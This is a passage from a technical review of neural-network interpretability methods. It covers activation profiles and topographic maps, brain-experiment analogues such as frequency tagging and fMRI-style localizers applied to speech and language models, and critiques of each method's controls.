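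Neither experiment therefore achieved both results. Mehrer and colleagues also had no time to test randomly chosen electrodes and pictures, so the shift in the second experiment might have occurred without the model's guidance. Still, the researchers fitted the placement to recorded responses and then used it to predict behaviour, which tests a map more rigorously than judging its appearance. Repeating the simulations with the units' positions shuffled would show whether the predictions depend on the map. Stimulation would then affect a random set of units instead of a cluster of similar ones, and equally good predictions would mean that the layout had contributed nothing.

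## What the profiles and maps have revealed in trained networks

Krug and colleagues have mostly tested their methods on small networks, often looking for a result they expected or an error they had planted. Such tests can show whether a method recovers something already known. To judge whether the method is worth using, we also need to know what a simpler tool would have found.

### Speech sounds in a network trained on letters

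Krug asked whether a network trained only to turn speech into letters also learns to represent phonemes. The experiment, which first appeared in *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, used the TIMIT recordings and a 12-layer network. Krug calculated a masked, normalized profile for each of 62 phoneme labels in every layer and clustered the profiles by similarity.

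The clustering program starts with each phoneme in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until it reaches a chosen cut-off distance. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their two most different members. Krug used cut-offs at the 87th, 90th, 93rd and 96th percentiles. A higher cut-off leaves fewer, larger clusters.

The Silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For one phoneme, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

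Silhouette score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

The program averages the scores over all phonemes. A phoneme with a = 2 and b = 3 scores 0.33. The highest possible score is 1, and a score near 0 means the phoneme is about as close to another cluster as to its own.

Krug set up a test with an expected answer by copying the first five layers of the six-layer phoneme network from the alignment test into a new 12-layer network. Krug kept these layers fixed while training the rest to output letters, then made a second version by training the copied layers further. Phonemes should form the best clusters in layer 5 of both networks because it is the deepest layer trained on phoneme labels. The table gives the scores averaged over the four cut-offs.

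| Network | Layer 5 | Layer 12 (output) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on letters | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| First five layers from the phoneme network, fixed | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| First five layers from the phoneme network, trained further | 0.16 | between 0.21 and 0.31 |

The scores in layer 5 agree with the prediction but support it only weakly. The largest difference between the networks is in the output layer, where the letter network scores higher. The expected jump from layer 4 to layer 5 appears only at the two highest cut-offs, and at the two lowest, the letter network scores better. Krug therefore recommends trying several cut-offs rather than one.

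The clusters are also hard to interpret. In layer 5 of the network with fixed phoneme layers, most phonemes fell into one large cluster. Krug takes this as a sign that the layer spreads the phonemes evenly and distinguishes them all. But a layer that hardly distinguished phonemes could also produce one large cluster. A simple classifier trained to predict the phoneme from the layer's activations would separate these explanations, because it would do well only if the layer distinguished the phonemes.

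In layer 5 of the network trained only on letters, one cluster contained nasals such as "n" and "ng", another contained several fricatives such as "s" and "sh", and another contained only the plosives "k", "p", "b" and "g". Three more consisted mainly of similar vowels. In layer 12, the phoneme clusters no longer matched these categories, but one of the letter clusters contained all the vowel letters. This is consistent with the network representing sounds halfway through and letters at the end.

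The Silhouette scores do not reflect this pattern. Letters scored higher than phonemes in every layer except the last two, and their best score was in layer 5, where only "j" stood apart from the rest. Krug suspects this happened because "j" was the rarest letter, with only 160 predictions. A high score does not guarantee meaningful clusters, so researchers still have to inspect them.

Meaningful clusters also don't prove that the network learned the categories. Fricatives resemble each other in the spectrogram, so an untrained network might also respond to them similarly. Krug inspected the clusters in layers 4, 5 and 12. Comparing them with clusters of the spectrograms and of an untrained network's activations would show how much training added.

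Krug did not present topographic maps of the speech networks, because 62 maps would be too many to compare and the maps of similar phonemes look almost the same. All the published maps therefore come from networks that classify images, although sound was the main reason for developing the method.

### Planted label errors

A network's answer can count as wrong because the picture is mislabeled. Krug deliberately mislabeled pictures in two data sets to see whether topographic maps would reveal the errors. For each class, Krug drew one map for the pictures that the network classified according to their label and one for the rest, which gives 20 maps for ten classes.

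In the first example, the network learned from correct labels in Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Krug then relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in the test data as trousers. The map for wrongly classified "trousers" looked very similar to the map for correctly classified T-shirts and quite different from the map for correctly classified trousers. The similarity exposes the labelling error, since it shows that the supposed trousers activate the network as T-shirts do. Krug and colleagues had found the same similarity with a simpler network and 200 pictures per group.

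In the second example, Krug relabelled 90% of the handwritten zeros in the training data as ones and tested the network on correctly labelled digits. This time, the maps for correctly and wrongly classified zeros looked alike, because the network had learned to classify similar pictures differently. These two maps do not show which label the zeros had received, so Krug split the mistakes by the network's answer and arranged the maps in a grid like a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each correct label.

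A confusion matrix would have pointed to both errors without any maps. The Fashion MNIST test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so Krug relabelled 900 T-shirts as "trouser". If the network recognises T-shirts about as well as other clothes (its overall accuracy was 84%), the matrix would show about 750 pictures labelled "trouser" but classified as "T-shirt". In the digit example, about 5,400 of the 6,000 training zeros were labelled "1". If Krug chose them at random, nothing in the pictures distinguishes them from the other 600, and a well-trained network should classify most test zeros as ones.

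One can tell whether the labels or the network are at fault by looking at the pictures, but not from the confusion matrix alone. In the first example, looking at a few pictures from the overfull cell would reveal T-shirts labelled as trousers. In the second, the test pictures are labelled correctly, so one would have to look at the training pictures labelled "1", nearly half of which are zeros.

The maps do not fully settle the question either, because similar maps for correct and wrong answers can also mean that the network cannot tell two classes apart. Krug found this pattern for sneakers and ankle boots, whose labels nobody had changed. If a network mistakes real trousers for T-shirts, their activations may resemble those of T-shirts, especially in the layers closest to the output.

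Krug chose an unrealistically high error rate to make the maps easier to understand. With fewer errors, averaging would hide them. If the test data contained 10 T-shirts labelled as trousers and the network also misclassified 40 real trousers, the T-shirts would make up only a fifth of the "wrongly classified trousers", and the map would mostly represent the other 40 pictures. Maps might be more useful for data that people cannot check at a glance, such as sensor readings, but these examples do not test that.

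### Face images

Krug and colleagues used maps to look for racial bias in VGG16, a convolutional network that recognises objects in photographs. Developers often reuse its layers as the first part of a new image classifier, so any bias in VGG16 could carry over. The researchers ran the network on photographs from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age. They drew a map of layer 6 for each of FairFace's seven "race" categories and for each of seven groups of randomly chosen photographs.

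The category maps were much easier to tell apart than the random-group maps, although the "Latino Hispanic" map could be mistaken for a random one. The "Black" and "Indian" maps looked particularly similar. The "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian" maps resembled each other and the "White" map, while the "Middle Eastern" and "Latino Hispanic" maps were unlike those of the other groups.

In the 2023 workshop paper *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps*, Krug, Olson and Stober examined layer 6 again and added layer 18. They describe a specific pattern for each category in layer 6. In layer 18, "Black" and "Indian" looked very similar, "Latino Hispanic" now resembled the two East Asian categories, and "Middle Eastern" and "White" had no clear pattern. For layer 6, Krug's thesis mentions only a small active region common to "Black" and "Indian", a weaker similarity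 than in the first paper. The researchers compared the maps by eye, and measuring the distance between the profiles would make such descriptions easier to check.

The workshop paper also grouped the photographs by gender and age. The maps for "Female" and "Male" were almost exact opposites, but subtracting a baseline produces this result for any two groups. Their colours were stronger than those of random groups in layer 18, but barely stronger in layer 6. Neighbouring age groups had similar maps, and in layer 18 the youngest and oldest groups differed most from the average. This would happen if a unit's activation simply rose with age, because the average would lie somewhere in the middle.

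Krug and colleagues caution that distinct maps do not mean a system built on VGG16 must be biased, because the system may not use the differences. They suggest using the maps to choose which biases to test for in the system's answers. A simple test is to run the system on photographs from each category and compare the error rates.

The maps also do not show why the groups differ. Skin colour, lighting, hairstyles and backgrounds could all affect the activations. Because the maps show averages, they do not show how well the activations predict which group a person belongs to. Suppose a unit's activations follow a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and the averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. With enough photographs, the averages would clearly differ, but guessing a person's group from this unit's activation would be right only 54% of the time.

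A classifier that predicts the category from all the activations in a layer would measure this separation directly. Guessing among seven equally large categories is right 14% of the time, so the amount by which the classifier beat 14% on new photographs would indicate how much information about the category the layer contains. The maps add an overview of which groups of units respond more strongly to each category.

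### Following a network through training

Krug and colleagues also used the maps to follow a small digit classifier as it learned. They trained it for one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images, in batches of 32, and saved it after each of the 1,875 batches. They calculated the layout from the final state and used it for all the earlier ones, so each unit stayed in the same place.

The first shapes appeared after about 20 batches, or 640 pictures. They became more detailed by about batch 120 and changed little after batch 500. The maps for "1" and "4" were almost finished by then, while some active regions for "0" and "6" later disappeared. Krug and colleagues infer that the network learns some digits more easily than others.

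The fixed layout partly explains why clear regions appear late. It places units together if they respond alike at the end of training. At batch 20, the network could already have groups of units that respond just as similarly, but if those groups had different members, they would be scattered over the map. Krug acknowledges that units may change their role during training. A new layout for each training state would avoid the problem, but units would then change position from one map to the next. Krug suggests updating one layout slightly at each step, though choosing the right amount of change would be difficult.

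Plotting the accuracy for each digit after every batch would show more directly which digits the network learns first. Accuracy would not show when the activations settle, but the distance between each saved profile and the final one would, and calculating it requires no layout. *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training* (Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl, 2021) takes a numerical approach of this kind and presents a technique for recording activation statistics efficiently as a network learns.

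### Activity and confidence

Krug, Olson and Stober (2023), in *Relation of Activity and Confidence when Training Deep Neural Networks*, combined the maps with the network's confidence. A digit classifier produces a score for each digit, and the softmax function converts the scores s₀ to s₉ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

output for digit k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₉)).

The confidence is the largest of these ten numbers. A group of predictions is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, for example if the network is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time.

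The researchers drew maps for the correct predictions, grouped by digit and confidence. Krug's thesis reports that clear regions formed mostly in accurate and confident groups, while overconfident groups had different or scattered patterns. All but one of the overconfident groups had low confidence. The exception was a group of sixes with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, whose accuracy of 0.72 was only slightly below the middle of that range.

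The network's design alone could produce much of the link between activity and confidence. Its single inner layer feeds directly into the scores, so doubling all of that layer's activations would double the scores, apart from the constant biases. With two possible answers, doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the confidence from 73% to 88%. Small group sizes may also explain the scattered maps of the overconfident groups.

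A plot of accuracy against confidence would identify the overconfident groups without any activations. Krug shows this information as a coloured background behind the maps. The maps could add to this by showing what distinguishes an overconfident prediction inside the network, but that would require larger groups and a harder task than MNIST. In their 2023 slides, Krug and colleagues list more complex models, longer training and better measures of confidence as future work.

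### Whether people can use the maps

Krug and colleagues describe the maps as interpretable without expert knowledge of machine learning, but they write that drawing useful conclusions from them takes practice. They advise starting with simple examples before looking at real networks.

The evidence comes from Krug's informal conversations with scientists, industry users and members of the public at conferences, trade fairs and outreach events. People generally liked the maps and understood the idea, but those seeing them for the first time needed an expert to explain the results in detail. Krug leaves a structured user study to future work.

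Such a study could give one group of participants the maps and another a confusion matrix with example pictures, then compare how quickly and how often each group finds a planted label error. It would also have to consider colour, because topographic activation maps rely entirely on red, white and blue. *See What I Mean?* (2025), a user study of heat maps that explain a network's decisions, found that the choice of colours significantly affected how visually impaired people used them.

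### Larger models and transformers

Profiles have a wider range of uses than maps. Krug mentions a study with Chatterjee and colleagues that calculated profiles for five large convolutional networks trained to recognise respiratory diseases in chest X-rays. However, no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply Krug's profiles or topographic activation maps to a transformer. The selected publications on OVGU Magdeburg's *Explainable AI* page, last updated in June 2025, include no such study. Later work that cites the maps, such as *Beyond topography* (2025), also concerns convolutional networks.

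Layer size is one obstacle for the maps. The computation for a profile grows in proportion to the number of units, but the layout compares every pair of units. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs, roughly a thousand times as many as a layer of 128. Computers can handle this, but the usual 100 × 100 pixel map would have fewer than three pixels per unit.

Several studies of speech transformers use similar averages or counts without drawing a map. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (2026), which examines how a model detects artificial speech, divides recordings into short frames and groups them by properties such as the program that generated the sound. For each unit, it counts how often the activation is among the highest 1% in a frame. Random activity would give a rate of 1%, so a unit that reaches 8% for one group is in the top 1% eight times as often as expected. Unlike a mean,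 this count does not increase when a few activations are extremely large.

*Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) also counts how often each unit is active in a group of frames. It keeps units that exceed a threshold for only one group. This removes units that respond to all speech, much as subtracting a baseline does. But it also discards a unit that is active for every group even if it is far more active for vowels, a difference that a normalized profile would show. The paper notes that earlier work with this method found sets of units for vowels, consonants and semivowels, which resembles Krug's result in layer 5.

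Other researchers have adopted event-based alignment. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) examines how two speech transformers represent pronunciations such as "tes" for "test". It uses timestamps to find the consonants in 6,760 examples and averages the activations over the frames they occupy. Because it averages within each recording rather than across recordings, the classifiers that examine each layer can still use differences between speakers. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) aligns recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface with spoken words and looks for peaks. It compares this approach with recent analyses of when Whisper's activations peak for particular kinds of phoneme.

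Classifiers show more directly what a layer represents. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) trained them on the layers of Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound. The classifiers identified the speaker's gender most accurately from layer 25, at 94.6%. Accuracy is easier to compare between layers than a map, but it does not show which units carry the information.

The LessWrong forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* combines activations and gradients in the language model Gemma-2-2B, much as Krug and Stober's alignment does. It selects units for which the product of the two is high and compares their activations across prompts that differ only slightly. Comparing several prompts sometimes revealed a recognisable role for units that seemed to respond to unrelated things in a single prompt. The post reports large effects that passed checks with randomly chosen units, but expresses less confidence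 that they extend to other tasks and models.

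## Brain experiments repeated on artificial networks

Some researchers repeat a whole brain experiment on a network rather than borrowing a single step of the analysis. They give the network the stimuli that people heard or read, process its activations the same way as the brain recordings, and compare the results. A similarity is informative only if neither the stimuli nor the analysis would have produced it anyway.

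### A spoken syllable in the brainstem and in a network

*Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem* (Beguš, Zhou and Zhao, 2023) compares averaged brain recordings with averaged activations in a convolutional network. The recordings came from an earlier EEG experiment by Zhao and Kuhl, which measured the brainstem responses of 14 native English speakers and 15 native Spanish speakers. The brainstem processes sound before the signal reaches the cortex.

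The stimulus was an artificial syllable lasting 100 milliseconds. It began with a 2-millisecond burst of noise and a 10-millisecond gap, followed by the vowel "a". English speakers heard it as "ba" and Spanish speakers as "pa", because the gap length that separates the two sounds differs between the languages. Each participant heard the syllable in two blocks of 3,000 trials. If the recording noise is independent across trials, averaging all 6,000 reduces it by a factor of about 77, which makes the weak brainstem response visible. The second peak of the averaged response, which marks the start of the vowel, came 0.9 milliseconds later in the Spanish speakers.

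For the network version, Beguš and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks on speech. Each consists of two convolutional networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into sound, and the discriminator learns to tell this sound from real recordings. The researchers trained two pairs for each language, using the first syllables of words, about 9,900 from the English TIMIT recordings and 20,400 from a collection of Mexican Spanish.

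### Why the average keeps its time axis

As in Krug and Stober's speech recogniser, the feature maps of these networks keep the order of time. For the layers they studied, Beguš and colleagues averaged the 64 feature maps separately at each time step k:

average(k) = (1/64) · [C₁(k) + C₂(k) + … + C₆₄(k)].

Suppose a layer has three feature maps, with the activations (0, 6, 1, 0), (0, 3, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 2, 0) over four time steps. Their average, (1, 3, 1, 1), shows that the layer was most active at the second time step, but not which feature maps were active then.

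Beguš and colleagues consider their network signal comparable to EEG because an electrode also adds up the activity of many cells at each moment. They need only one run because the network's response to the syllable never varies. Krug's profiles keep the feature maps separate and average over inputs instead.

Opposite electric fields cancel in EEG, but activations hardly cancel in the network average, because the activation function removes or shrinks negative values. The network average also differs from EEG by giving every feature map the same weight.

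### Similar waveforms

When the discriminator received the original syllable, the average activation of its first layer had a peak for the burst and one for each vibration of the voice, as the brainstem response does. Between the burst and 130 milliseconds, the two signals had a correlation of 0.74 for English and 0.77 for Spanish. For two vibrations between 80 and 100 milliseconds, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.82.

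Beguš and colleagues stress that the signals look alike without any transformation. However, they calculated the correlations using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses parts of two signals until they match as well as possible. This raises the correlation between almost any two signals with similar peaks.

The sound itself could also explain much of the similarity. The pitch of the vowel falls from 95 to 90 hertz, so the sound wave repeats about every 11 milliseconds. Any system that follows the wave will have peaks at the same spacing, whether or not it has learned anything about speech. Beguš and colleagues warn that correlations can arise in untrained models. Comparing the brainstem response with an untrained network, and with the sound wave alone, would show how much training contributes to the similarity.

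### Differences between English and Spanish

Both groups heard the same syllable, so the sound cannot explain a difference between the two languages. Beguš and colleagues therefore measured the time between each peak in the sound and the matching peak in the layer's activation.

Four discriminators and one syllable are too few for a statistical test. To get more data, the researchers searched for random inputs that made each generator imitate the syllable. They obtained 74 usable imitations and analysed the second-to-last layer of the generators that produced them. They then fed the same imitations to the discriminators. In the table, the vibrations of the vowel are numbered from its start, and the last two rows include only differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

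| Signal | English earlier | Spanish earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem response | start of the vowel, by 0.9 ms | none |
| Discriminator, original syllable (not tested) | vibration 1, by 0.5 ms, and several later ones | not reported |
| Generator, imitations | vibrations 4 and 5, by 1.0 and 1.3 ms | none |
| Discriminator, imitations | vibration 3, by 0.6 ms | vibration 6, by 0.8 ms |

The match between brains and networks is weaker than Beguš and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the differences have the same direction and size in both, but the brain difference occurs at the start of the vowel, where neither test with imitations found a reliable difference. The direction also depends on the researchers' choice to remove the minus signs from the sound wave before looking for its peaks. Without this step, the difference between the English and Spanish networks reversed.

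The delays also have different meanings. Those in the brainstem include the time signals take to travel from cell to cell, which has no equivalent in a convolutional layer. The position of the layer's peak depends on which part of each vibration its filters respond to. Beguš and colleagues accept that the causes may differ. For example, the brain's delay might reflect the gap before the vowel, while the network's reflects how vowels sound in each language. The two collections of recordings differ in more than language, so training networks on a second collection for each language would be a useful check.

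Other evidence places clear effects of language later in the auditory system. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* compares the layers of speech networks with brain responses to natural speech. Successive layers corresponded to successive stages from the auditory nerve to the cortex, and the networks revealed language-specific responses in a part of the cortex beyond the primary auditory area. This doesn't rule out an effect of language in the brainstem, but it suggests that deeper layers are a better place to look for such effects.

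### Frequency tagging

In a frequency-tagging experiment, the researcher presents words or syllables at a fixed rate and looks for the same rate in the brain's response. A Fourier transform measures how strongly the response repeats at each frequency, producing a spectrum with a peak at the frequency of each regular rhythm.

Ding, Melloni and colleagues (2016) used this method to study sentence structure. They played people Chinese syllables at four per second, or one-syllable English words slightly more slowly. In the main conditions, every two syllables formed a word or phrase and every four formed a sentence, such as "fat rat sensed fear". The sentences followed one another without pauses. The researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG), a relative of EEG.

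The spectrum had peaks at 4, 2 and 1 hertz, the rates of the syllables, phrases and sentences. When Ding and colleagues played only two-syllable verb phrases, the 1-hertz peak disappeared. Sentences made of a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable noun phrase produced no significant peak at 2 hertz. Shuffled syllables produced only the 4-hertz peak. The researchers concluded that the brain groups words into phrases and sentences.

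Later work also found the peaks with EEG. According to *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension*, they appear in activity that has the same timing on every trial, but not in activity whose timing varies, so they remain after the averaging used for ERPs.

### How single words can produce the same peaks

*Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (Frank and Yang, 2018) showed that the peaks do not require knowledge of sentences. Nearly every sentence in the English stimuli has the same order of adjective, noun, verb and noun, so a system that reacts to these kinds of words, one word at a time, will repeat its response every four words.

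A short sequence shows how this works: "fat rat sensed fear dry fur rubs skin". Suppose one unit outputs 1 for every adjective and 0 for other words, a second does the same for nouns and a third for verbs. With four words per second and a pattern (a, b, c, d) that repeats every four words, the Fourier transform gives these strengths per sentence:

strength at 1 hertz = √((a − c)² + (b − d)²)

strength at 2 hertz = |a − b + c − d|.

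| Unit responds to | Output for four words | Strength at 1 hertz | Strength at 2 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nouns | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Verbs | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Power is the square of the strength. The total power of the three units is 2 at 1 hertz and 6 at 2 hertz, although none of them combines one word with another. The units for adjectives and verbs also peak at 2 hertz, even though each responds only once per sentence, because a rhythm that isn't a smooth wave generally also has power at multiples of its frequency, called harmonics.

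The peak at 4 hertz arises more simply, from whatever changes each time a new word arrives. The peak does not appear in this example because one value per word is too few to show what happens within a word.

Frank and Yang did this calculation with the original stimuli. They represented each word by a list of about 300 numbers, which a small network had learned from the contexts in which words appear in a large collection of text. Words with similar meanings and grammatical uses have similar lists. Each word had the same list in every context. For Chinese syllables, they averaged the lists of all the words that begin with the syllables heard so far.

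They then added random noise, let each word's numbers take effect shortly after the word began, and calculated the spectrum. With 12 simulated participants, they found nearly the same peaks as in the brain recordings in all five conditions. One exception was a very small extra peak at 1 hertz for the shuffled syllables, which had kept their original positions within the sentence. Frank and Yang had adjusted the noise and the delay until the English results resembled the recordings, but neither setting can create a rhythm that repeats every four words.

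The brain may still track sentences. Frank and Yang mention another model that does build phrases and sentences and predicts similar spectra, so the spectra alone don't show which explanation is right. They propose a test that keeps adjectives and verbs in place but replaces the nouns with random words of other kinds, as in "fat soon sensed under". The adjective and verb units from the table would still have peaks at 1 hertz, but the brain's peak should disappear if it depends on sentences.

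The dispute has continued. *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity* defends the view that the brain's rhythms reflect sentence structure. *Exploring the Interplay Between Language Comprehension and Cortical Tracking* compares native English speakers with Spanish and Catalan speakers who learned English as a second language. Both groups heard the same recordings, but only the native speakers' responses peaked at the sentence rate, so the sound alone cannot create that peak. But the second-language listeners may have known the individual words less well, which would weaken the peak under Frank and Yang's explanation too.

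### Frequency tagging in language models

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, applied the method to six language models: GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. They fed each model a long series of four-word English or four-syllable Chinese sentences and recorded one activation per word or syllable from each unit in its feedforward layers. When a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the activations for those tokens.

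A language model has no clock, so the researchers chose to count four words as one second. A peak at "1 hertz" therefore means that a unit's activation repeats every four words. With one value per word, the highest frequency the spectrum can show is 2 hertz.

An and colleagues selected units in two steps:

1. They shuffled each unit's activations 1,000 times and kept the unit if its original value at 1 or 2 hertz fell outside the middle 95% of the shuffled values.
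2. They compared the unit's response to the original text with its response to text with scrambled word order. Units whose difference was at least two standard deviations above the mean counted as sentence units (1 hertz) or phrase units (2 hertz).

All six models contained both kinds of unit. They were mostly in late layers in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, in middle layers in GPT-2, and in early layers in the Gemma models. The newer Llama and Gemma versions had fewer of them. At most, they made up 11% of a layer in Llama 2, but only 4.5% in its successor Llama 3.1. The highest share was 27% for the first Gemma and 22% for Gemma 2.

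Finding such units is weak evidence, because the second step sets its threshold relative to the units themselves. In any bell curve, 2.3% of values lie at least two standard deviations above the mean. The share of such units in each layer is more informative, because the threshold does not determine which layers they are in.

The control text has a more serious weakness. An and colleagues, who know of Frank and Yang's objection, scrambled the words so that nouns and verbs no longer occur at fixed positions, but this also destroys the phrases and sentences. A unit that responds to every verb and to no other words would lose its rhythm in the scrambled text and so would count as a sentence unit. Frank and Yang propose a text that keeps the adjectives and verbs in place but has no sentences, which would separate the two explanations in a language model as well as in people.

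Layers with many sentence units also had many phrase units, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99 in the six models. An and colleagues infer that similar mechanisms process phrases and sentences. Harmonics can also explain the correlation. The verb unit in the table above is equally strong at both frequencies, so units that respond to one kind of word would produce the same correlation.

The results for natural text have a similar explanation. An and colleagues found peaks at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 hertz for sentences of eight syllables, and at about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 hertz for sentences of nine. These are the first four multiples of the sentence rate, which is 4/8 or 4/9 hertz, so a unit that responded only to the first syllable of each sentence would have all four peaks. An and colleagues instead attribute the peaks to rhythms within the sentences, such as three-syllable phrases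 and a pause for breath near the middle.

### Comparing the models with recordings from the brain

An and colleagues also recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 26 native speakers of Chinese. Each trial consisted of nine four-syllable sentences or 18 two-syllable phrases, with 40 trials of each kind. To find rhythms that were locked to the speech, they calculated the coherence between trials. If φₖ is the phase of a rhythm on trial k, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle, then

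coherence = |(1/N) · [e^(iφ₁) + e^(iφ₂) + … + e^(iφ_N)]|.

This measure represents each trial as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of its phase, and takes the length of the average arrow. The result is 1 if the phase is the same on every trial, and averages about 0.14 for 40 trials with random phases.

Responses at the phrase rate became less common from the first auditory area to the frontal cortex, while responses at the sentence rate became more common. Regions with many electrodes responding at one rate did not tend to have many responding at the other, unlike the layers of the models.

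To compare models with brains, the researchers divided the recordings into six conditions and calculated how similar the spectra were for each pair of conditions. They did the same for the models and correlated the two sets of similarities. For each layer, they averaged the correlations of the 100 electrodes that matched it best. As a check, they trained a regression to predict the brain spectra from the models' spectra. The table gives the results for the left half of the brain.

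| Model | Matching similarities, sentences | Prediction, sentences | Prediction, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.654 | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| Gemma | 0.582 | 0.467 | 0.465 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.644 | 0.469 | 0.465 |
| Llama 2 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.446 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.514 | 0.463 | 0.451 |
| GLM-4 | 0.630 | 0.471 | 0.449 |

Choosing the best 100 electrodes inflates these correlations. Six conditions form only 15 pairs, and correlations between unrelated lists of 15 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.27. Among 1,000 electrodes unrelated to the model, the best 100 would still average about 0.47. Shuffling the conditions and repeating the selection would give the right baseline.

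An and colleagues emphasise that Llama 3.1 resembles the brain less than Llama 2 does, and suggest this is because it was trained on more computer code and artificial text. The difference is large in the first column, but very small in the second and reversed in the third. By contrast, the left half of the brain scored higher than the right with both methods, which fits its larger role in language. But if the left half also had more electrodes, its best 100 would score higher for that reason alone.

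### Finding the language units of a model

Localizers come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain. The exact position of the language regions varies from person to person, so researchers first find them with a standard contrast, a comparison between two conditions. Participants read sentences and lists of invented words, and researchers treat the places that respond more strongly to sentences as that person's language network.

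In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, such as "umly" and "goving". They counted each number that a transformer layer passes on as a unit, so a version of Llama 3 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.

For each unit, they calculated Welch's t, which divides the difference between the two mean activations by its standard error:

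t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit's means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1. With 240 stimuli in each condition, t is 5.5. If another unit's means differ by 1 but its standard deviations are 4, t is only 2.7. The localizer therefore prefers a small but consistent difference to a large and irregular one, unlike a plain difference of means. The units with the highest t-values form the model's language network. In the Llama example, the top 1% is about 1,311 units.

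### How the language units respond to other text

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested ten of the models with new sentences and non-words, so that they did not describe the units using the same data they had used to select them. They also added two conditions from brain research: scrambled real words, and sentences that kept their grammar but had invented words in place of the main ones, as in "after the bonter melivered the perlen".

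In the human language network, sentences produce the strongest response and scrambled non-words the weakest, with the other two conditions in between. The selected units had a similar pattern, while random units did not. Part of this is expected, since the researchers chose units that respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words. But that choice does not determine where the other two conditions fall. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the units respond less to equations and computer code than to sentences, which the selection does not guarantee either.

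They also used the units to predict fMRI responses of people reading the same text. The language units predicted the responses better than random units, but only when the prediction used a small share of the model's units. With larger shares, random units contained enough information to do about as well.

### Switching off the language units

Next, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the units, or switched them off, while the model ran. As a control, they switched off the same number of units chosen at random from the rest of the model, using three random sets per model.

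Without any ablation, all the models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After losing 1% of their units at random, the five models shown in the paper still did so, except that Gemma-2B changed the dog to a lamb. After losing the top 1% of language units, all five produced nonsense. Mistral-7B, for example, repeated the word "fool".

The researchers measured the damage with three collections of language tests. One, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the model should give the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability than a slightly altered one. Switching off the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in the Llama example, lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.1 for switching off random units. The losses were much larger in judging grammar and recognising the mood of a text than in deciding whether a passage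 answers a question.

Removing an equal number of random units controls for how many units are removed, but not for their layer or activation size. If the selected units are mostly in late layers or have unusually large activations, removing them could disrupt the model more than removing random units, regardless of what the selected units respond to. Each unit is one number in the residual stream, so setting it to zero after layer 20 erases what all 20 layers have added to it. A closer control would choose random units from the same layers with activations of similar size.

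*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) also includes random controls, but it uses classifiers rather than a localizer to find units for parts of speech in Llama 3. The table gives the share of cases in which the part of speech changed after ablation.

| Part of speech | Selected units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
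| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The selected units clearly matter more than random ones for all four, though for nouns more than three quarters of the cases did not change.

### Localizers for reasoning and social understanding

Neuroscientists have localizers for other abilities too. The brain's multiple demand network responds more to hard tasks than to easy ones, and its theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe or want. AlKhamissi and colleagues used both contrasts on the ten models, switched off the top 1% of units for each contrast, and gave the models mathematics problems and stories about true and false beliefs.

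Removing the multiple demand units hurt performance on difficult problems more than removing random units in only three of the ten models. Removing the theory of mind units hurt performance on false belief problems more than removing random units in four. In the other models, the difference was not significant. Because the localizers rank units, they select some in every model, but those units are often no more important for the task than others.

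*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) studies these two abilities in 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Its controls include random units and the units least active during the task. Including the least active units tests an assumption behind the localizer, because a unit can be important for a task without being strongly active.

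### Networks that explain ERPs

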